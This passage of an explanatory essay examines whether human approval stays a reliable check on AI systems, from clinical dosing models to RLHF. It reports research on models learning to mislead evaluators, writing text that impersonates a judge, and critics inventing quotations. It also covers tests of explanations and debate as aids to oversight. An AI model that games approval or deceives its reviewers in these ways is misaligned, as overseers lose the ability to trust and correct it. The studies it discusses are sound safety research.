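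They also compare the result with randomised trials of the drug itself. In those trials, vasopressin or similar drugs reduced deaths by about 5% in relative terms, and the range of uncertainty included no effect. OVISS was about timing, and good timing could matter more than the drug's average effect, but a benefit this large should still make people cautious. More encouragingly, the system did well on three separate sets of patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues stated clearly that they were developing a treatment policy, not proving that it worked.

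*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most results of this kind are hypotheses for later trials. The obvious trial, and the one London would ask for, would show the advice to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' survival with that of other doctors' patients. It would test whether the advice helps when doctors are free to refuse it, but not whether the refusals were right. To learn that, a hospital would sometimes have to give the dose the doctor had rejected, again at random. An ethics committee might allow this when specialists consider both doses reasonable, but it would be unlikely to allow it for the doses that look dangerous, which are the ones in dispute.

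### The rule that doctors could correct

The pneumonia model is the clearest case of doctors improving on what a system had learned. Its asthma rule came from the same kind of gap in the records as the invented sepsis example, but here the doctors knew that the records left out the prompt intensive care that patients with asthma usually got.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model. It scores each fact about the patient, such as age or a test result, scores some pairs of facts, and adds up the results. Doctors can view each score as a graph. The asthma rule appeared again, along with similar rules for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Because the scores are separate, doctors could remove or redraw a misleading one without changing the others.

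The doctors got a model they could read without losing accuracy. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an opaque method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the project's first round in the 1990s.

Correcting the model reduced its apparent accuracy because the corrected version fits the old records less well, so a hospital that chose between the two versions by AUC would choose the dangerous one.

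The correction also applied to every future patient. A doctor who could only veto individual recommendations would have seen the rule's effect one patient at a time, as a low risk score for someone with asthma. She might have overruled the score, or, given the program's good record, assumed that it reflected something reassuring in the test results.

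## Whether human approval stays reliable when systems are trained to win it

The AI Clinician learned which doses to recommend from whether patients survived, so its training never rewarded it for making a dose look right to a doctor. But developers train most language models partly on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the original model to give answers with high predicted ratings. An overseer who later reviews that model's work applies the kind of judgement the model was trained to satisfy.

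### What training on approval rewards

Suppose a model is right a share s of the time, and evaluators approve a share a of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

sa + (1 − s)w

If a model is right half the time, and people approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 55% of its answers overall. If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 58%. If its accuracy stays the same but its wrong answers become convincing enough that people approve 60% of them, approval rises to 65%. Training favours whichever change raises approval more easily. On average, a right answer gains more approval than a wrong one only by the difference between their approval rates, so the worse evaluators are at telling them apart, the less training rewards being right.

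Confident wording can raise w, and so can putting errors where people rarely look. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references. People can tell these from real ones only by checking them, which takes a lot of work and which training on preferences usually skips. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks like these.

### Misled evaluators and a failed replication

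*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

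The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on users' votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
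|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. In the programming task, c, the share of bad work that reviewers reject, fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. This wasn't for lack of effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

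Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found serious faults in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. Because the reward model was never given the story, it couldn't have recognised a right answer.

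Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot votes, but with a newer model that saw the full stories and reasoned before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

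Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since hurried evaluators can't check a long story either. That is true of some evaluators, but the paper had presented its training as standard and never mentioned that information had been cut. Its percentages are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are more relevant to overseers who lack the information they need to judge, as they would with a strategy nobody understands. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

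Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide cleaner evidence, although their judge was a language model. They trained a stronger Google Gemini model to win the judge's approval for solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, yet its approval kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The model learned this trick without being taught it, though people might not fall for it.

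### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

An explanation helps an overseer only if it widens the gap between a and w. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems that most of them couldn't solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation.

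The last two columns show the value of reviewing 100 answers, half of them right, calculated with the formula cH − fG. Accepting a right answer gains 1 unit, and accepting a wrong one loses either 1 or 5.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Value if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 94.7 |
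| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 8.0 | 92.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 7.5 | 105.5 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 10.5 | 102.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 10.4 | 116.6 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised both, so it is useful when the penalty for mistakes is small but slightly worse than no explanation when the penalty is five times as large. Presenting arguments for and against worked best when the penalty was large. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

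People were also poor judges of which explanations were informative. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, yet people rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning.

Explanations worked much better in one of the tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). People answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer followed it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With a written explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

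On visual puzzles, the same kind of help, an explanation from the AI, mainly made people more confident. In a study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After they also saw an explanation, accuracy was little changed at 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the wording of a logic question and notice where it goes wrong, while a fluent description of a visual pattern is harder to test. This agrees with the studies of over-reliance that Buijsman cites. However, the logic result comes from groups of only 20, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

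### Why agreement is a poor measure of oversight

Like clinicians' override rates, the rate at which people approve an AI's decisions doesn't show whether their review is useful. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones, so she approves 91% of the decisions. Another also approves 91%, but he rejects decisions at random, which stops 9 wrong ones and 81 right ones. A third approves everything, including all 100 wrong decisions.

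Trust is no better as a measure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when people read reasoning with planted flaws, those who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it even if they had missed the flaw. Higher agreement was associated with fewer detected errors.

People also don't reliably learn from experience that an adviser is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. After five conversations, participants who had learned the correct answer each time followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Participants who hadn't learned the answers followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable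 one 48%.

Feedback also has a weakness, because it taught participants which assistant to trust rather than how to judge a claim. When some assistants argued for a wrong answer after being right four times in a row, they still persuaded people more often than chance. An AI that is right about everything its overseers can check could therefore win their approval for a wrong answer they are unable to check.

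The more work AI produces, the less likely people are to review it properly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI will produce more work than people can read long before it produces work that experts can't understand, and that approving output without understanding it is meaningless. The second claim is too strong for work that can be checked without being understood, such as Lean proofs, but it is fair when reading is the reviewer's only check and they don't have time to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that such a reviewer can create an illusion of control and may be blamed for failures that the system's designers caused.

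### Better evaluators, critics and debate

Using better evaluators may not be enough to solve this, because Wen and colleagues had already chosen experienced people, tested their skill and paid them more for correct judgements. More time or expertise might have helped, but the researchers didn't test either.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple aids with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first study, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its participants had probably done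 well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Another approach is to give the evaluator an AI critic. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject, so many scores before the discussion were below the 50% expected from guessing.

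| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is encouraging, but part of it may come from the low starting point. The difference of about nine points between the first two groups' final scores could also be chance, because the percentages imply groups of only about 80 and 90 people. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

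Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the single adviser, because the researchers assigned it a side and it often had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that an adviser free to choose its answer is a better baseline. Carro and colleagues also got mixed results when AI models did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. This matters because people can't judge all the answers a model produces in training, so developers will want AI judges.

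These experiments used debate only to inform a judge. Kenton and colleagues also used it in training, by adding a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. It then stayed close to that peak, whereas without a critic it declined. Developers who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability probably matters more than the small gain of two points.

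The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply partly offset this. The researchers also tried a remedy closer to process supervision, in which they dropped the critic and told the model to set out its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. All of these experiments were in mathematics, where a judge can at least redo the calculations. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on questions without a definite answer.

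### Whether today's oversight will last

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a May report from Britain's AISI, considered a less ambitious kind of oversight, which only has to detect unwanted behaviour. They interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research, and found that existing methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning in readable text. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and judged that newer methods were not ready to make up for the loss.

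These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed about several of them. But developers don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on, so oversight could weaken without anyone noticing. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track these properties and report changes. The same advice applies to human approval, because a, w and the gap between them can change every time a developer retrains a model.

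### When approval adds information

How much an approval should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio between the two rates. The odds that an approved answer is right are

odds before approval × a / w

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were right, so the odds started at 1. People who saw only the answer approved 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.1, so an approved answer had about a 53% chance of being right. For people who saw arguments for and against, the ratio was about 1.4 and the chance was 59%. The stricter reviewer in the example at the start, who approves 70% of good decisions and 20% of bad ones, has a ratio of 3.5, so their approval would raise an even chance to 78%.

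*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly divides the overseer's failures into two kinds. A check may miss a false claim even when someone performs it properly, or a person may perform a good check badly. Practice and more time can reduce the second kind of failure but not the first, which is the problem when two simple tests can't expose a faulty program.

An organisation could estimate w by planting known mistakes among the decisions its reviewers see, but these may be easier to catch than the mistakes training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model. A better estimate would use the current model's own mistakes, identified later by a more reliable check than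 the reviewer's impression, such as a full set of tests or the eventual outcome.

Approval adds information if reviewers are clearly less likely to approve the current system's wrong answers than its right ones. If they approve both equally often, the ratio of the two approval rates, a/w, is 1, and their approval shows only that the answer was persuasive. If no one can ever find out which approved answers were wrong, no one can tell how close to 1 the ratio has come.
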